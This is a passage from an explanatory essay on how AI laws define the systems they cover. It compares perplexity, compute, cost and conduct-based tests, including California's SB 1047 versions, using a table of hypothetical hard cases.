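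Even so, a criminal law needs clearer boundaries than this one has. Reason reports that it punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and that it never defines "recursive self-improvement", the process of AI building better AI that Casar has said he most wants to stop. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban.

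### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

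perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p )

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The sum runs over all N tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

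Perplexity has the advantages of requiring little computation and giving a single number on a continuous scale. The exponent in its formula is the model's *cross-entropy loss*, which Caputo says falls reliably as developers add compute and data. He considers this loss reasonably well correlated with practical ability across many valuable tasks. Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms.

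Perplexity is undefined for a planner without language, which assigns no probabilities to words. A regulator could measure how well the planner predicts something else, such as the next reading from a power plant, but that number would not be comparable with a chatbot's, because a steady plant is easy for any system to predict. The chess-only planner does assign probabilities to moves, so anyone could calculate its perplexity on a collection of human games. But it plays better than people and often differently, so its score might get worse as it got stronger.

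The other hard cases fare little better. The robot policy no longer has the part that writes text. The office agent's notes may make it a much better hacker without improving its prediction of ordinary prose. An ensemble could be scored token by token, but that score wouldn't measure its supposed advantage in dividing up long jobs.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. This objection applies most strongly to Silver and Sutton's proposed agents, which would learn mostly through reinforcement learning.

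### Rules about conduct

The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020) that there may be no right definition of a robot or an AI, because the technologies are too varied and change too quickly. Even a careful definition can turn out too broad, too narrow or irrelevant within a few years. They criticise a California law on social media bots for defining "bot" too broadly, and federal vehicle standards for presuming that every driver is human.

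They advise legislators to regulate conduct rather than kinds of machine. A law against breaking into computers applies to the owner of a chatbot and the owner of a planner, so courts don't have to determine what kind of machine broke in. Where the law must distinguish robots from other things, they recommend that courts decide case by case, using functional criteria.

Conduct rules would cover all five hard cases once something had gone wrong, but frontier AI laws mostly concern what happens before then. A company can't publish a safety plan ahead of training unless it knows the duty applies to it, and an official can't issue licences to a class that a court will identify only after an accident. For harms that kill thousands of people, later liability may also be of little use, because the company could never pay the damages. Casey and Lemley's advice is therefore weaker for the harms these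 laws address than for ordinary ones.

They also advise legislators who need a definition anyway to make it as short-lived and contingent as possible and to leave it to regulators. A narrow rule that expires may therefore do better than a broad, permanent one. If a legislature covers only large language models for two years, it knows what it is regulating, and the expiry date forces it to reconsider whether to cover planners and robots. If compute grows fivefold a year, a compute threshold would lag by at most a factor of 25 before its renewal. California's annual review creates no such pressure, since the legislature can ignore the advice. However, a law with an expiry date could lapse if the legislature fails to agree on a renewal, which would benefit a company that had nearly finished a dangerous model.

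### Combining the tests

How a law joins its tests can matter as much as which tests it uses. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 joined its compute and performance tests with "or", so the second test could only widen the law. The final version replaced the performance test with a training cost of more than $100 million and joined the tests with "and", so the cost test could only narrow the law. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the May version guarded against under-inclusion and the final version against over-inclusion. At the price Harned cites, the general planner would cost $140 million to $200 million to train. If computing became half as expensive, an identical planner would cost no more than $100 million and fall outside the final version.

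A stronger combination would use compute as a first filter and a test of dangerous abilities as a backup. The last row of the table sets out this definition for comparison with the Californian versions. It covers any system whose training passed 10^26 operations, unless the developer shows that the system has no dangerous abilities. It also covers any system that can do one of the things on California's list, however it was built.

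| Definition | General planner | Robot policy | Guide and library | Agent with notes | 50 specialists | Chess-only planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California formula | Unclear | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| SB 1047, May 2024: compute or performance | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Covered |
| SB 1047, final: compute and cost | Covered, while costly enough | Covered, while costly enough | Probably not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Covered, while costly enough |
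| Compute presumption or dangerous ability | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered until shown harmless |

The EU's systemic-risk category is already built this way, except that its backstop, the Commission's power to designate, covers only general-purpose models. If that limit were removed, the Commission could designate a virus-designing model or a dangerous planner without first proving that it was general-purpose.

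The last row looks better than it would be in practice, because the table assumes somebody knows what each system can do. Only the planner, the robot policy and the chess program are over the compute line, so only their developers would have a clear signal to test. For the other three, the law would need a different trigger, and company size is the most promising. The law could require any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI to test each new product for the listed abilities, in the form customers will use, with its notes, tools and router attached. A smaller company would have to test only if it had good reason to suspect a danger. Nobody would have to test a patchwork of agents from many companies, since no single company builds it.
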